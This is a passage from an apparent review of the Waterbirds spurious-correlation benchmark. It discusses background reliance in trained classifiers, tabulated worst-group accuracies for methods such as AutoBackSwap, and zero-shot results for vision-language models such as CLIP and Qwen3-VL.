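The reweighted network gives more weight to images from small groups. K is high if this makes the correct labels on the worst group much more probable, which means the spurious cue is a large part of the difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The negative correlation may therefore be more informative about NICO++, where the spurious cue seems not to be the main difficulty, than about Waterbirds.

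A good benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar K. On this measure, Waterbirds tied for first with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Both scored 0.41. Agreement between near copies probably raised both scores, so the result is weaker support for Waterbirds than it first appears.

Citybirds shows that the results aren't limited to forests and lakes, but the best method there was different. In the researchers' own runs, a method called LISA did best on Waterbirds, with 87.0%, but its 88.5% on Citybirds was two points below simple reweighting. Small differences at the top of a Waterbirds ranking are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

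This evidence doesn't extend directly to Waterbirds-100, where reweighting only balances the two classes. K therefore no longer compares a network that uses the background with one that training has discouraged from using it.

### Recent results for trained classifiers

Methods that add counterexamples have nearly closed the gap between the two versions of Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer published the worst-group accuracies below in June 2026. Their version of Waterbirds-100 drops the images whose bird and background conflict, instead of moving those birds to matching backgrounds. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

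| Method | 95%, ResNet-50 | 100%, ResNet-50 | 95%, ViT | 100%, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

AutoBackSwap loses about one point when the conflict images are removed, while standard training loses more than 40. The method takes only modest manual work, since one person marked the birds in the 287 images in a little over four hours.

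With standard training, the ViT, a newer architecture, did worse than the ResNet-50 on both versions. The researchers used a general recipe to adapt the settings for the ViT and did not retune them, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

The ResNet-50 settings used for the 100% version were tuned on the 95% version, partly by worst-group validation accuracy. Conflict images therefore influenced the settings even though the 100% training set has none. This applies to every method in the comparison, so it can't explain AutoBackSwap's large lead.

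AutoBackSwap has no published score in the reversed setting. In principle the method should work there too, because its new images combine birds and scenes at random, and labelling them by the scene instead of the bird would train a background classifier. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds would probably matter more for that task.

Researchers have also started using Waterbirds to test changes to a model's internal features. SWORDBENCH, the concept-removal benchmark described earlier (Zaigrajew et al., May 2026), finds each concept's direction from up to 500 images with the concept and 500 without it.

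The benchmark tests whether removing that direction corrects a classifier's answers, but it runs this test only on images to which the researchers had artificially added a concept, such as a watermark. Its measurements on Waterbirds therefore don't show whether a classifier relies on the bird once the direction is removed. Waterbirds would suit this test too, because experimenters can paste the same bird onto both kinds of background.

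### Why vision-language models take a different test

Waterbirds-100 tests whether a network relies on the bird or the background when both predict the label in its training images. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can answer without seeing any of those images. The text prompt, "landbird or waterbird?", already makes clear that the answer should depend on the bird.

The 95% and 100% versions are the same test for a model that was not trained on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, for example, a version of CLIP with no Waterbirds training scores 47.2% on the worst group on both.

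A model that was not trained on Waterbirds can still make mistakes because of the background, but it must have learned the association in its earlier training, for example from captions of ducks on lakes. *SpurLens* (2025) makes this distinction and adds that such models may also fail because the composites look unlike their training images. It reports accuracies on Waterbirds from 13.2% to 99.8% for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Mislabelled towhees and an unusual definition of "waterbird" can cause further errors.

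The table shows worst-group accuracy for several models not trained on Waterbirds. SAM 3 outlines objects named in a prompt, and its answer here is the class with the largest outlined area.

| Model and prompt | Worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-bigG | 31.5% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 35.2% | Păduraru and colleagues |
| CLIP, ViT-L, with background words in the prompts | 50.3% | Păduraru and colleagues |
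| SAM 3 | 38.0% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | Roder and Schweighofer |

The background words help CLIP because the prompts then describe each class of bird in surroundings such as a forest or a lake. The model compares the image with all the prompts for a class and keeps the best match. The 15-point gain suggests that the scene caused many of the original errors.

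Qwen3-VL is a larger model that reasons in text before it answers. Its prompt asked whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and told it to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. So the background influences this model's answers, and the instruction reduces the effect.

How much of the effect remains is less clear. Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy was 86.5%, but neither that figure nor the worst-group score shows which group had the lowest accuracy or whether the model's wrong answers matched the background. Separate accuracies for the four groups would help.

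CLIP's results on Spawrious show that its accuracy depends heavily on the subject of the images. The same version that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds scored between 79.6% and 92.4% on the worst group across the six versions of Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP saw many dogs during training, and that dog breeds have no strong natural link to deserts or beaches, as waterbirds do to water.

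These results also provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Qwen3-VL dates from 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a different set of spurious cues, and several of those models also date from 2025.

Roder and Schweighofer scored Qwen3-VL only on naming the bird. How well large vision-language models do in the reversed setting appears to be unknown. Asking for the background would test whether a model can follow either instruction. As with CLIP, changing the prompt would produce a different set of answers, so a model could score 100% in both settings.

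A closer equivalent of Waterbirds-100 would show the model a few matched images with neutral labels, such as A for landbirds on land and B for waterbirds on water, and then ask it to label conflict images. As in the training set for an ordinary classifier, the labels in these examples could refer to either the bird or the background. The experimenter could score the same answers by bird and by background.
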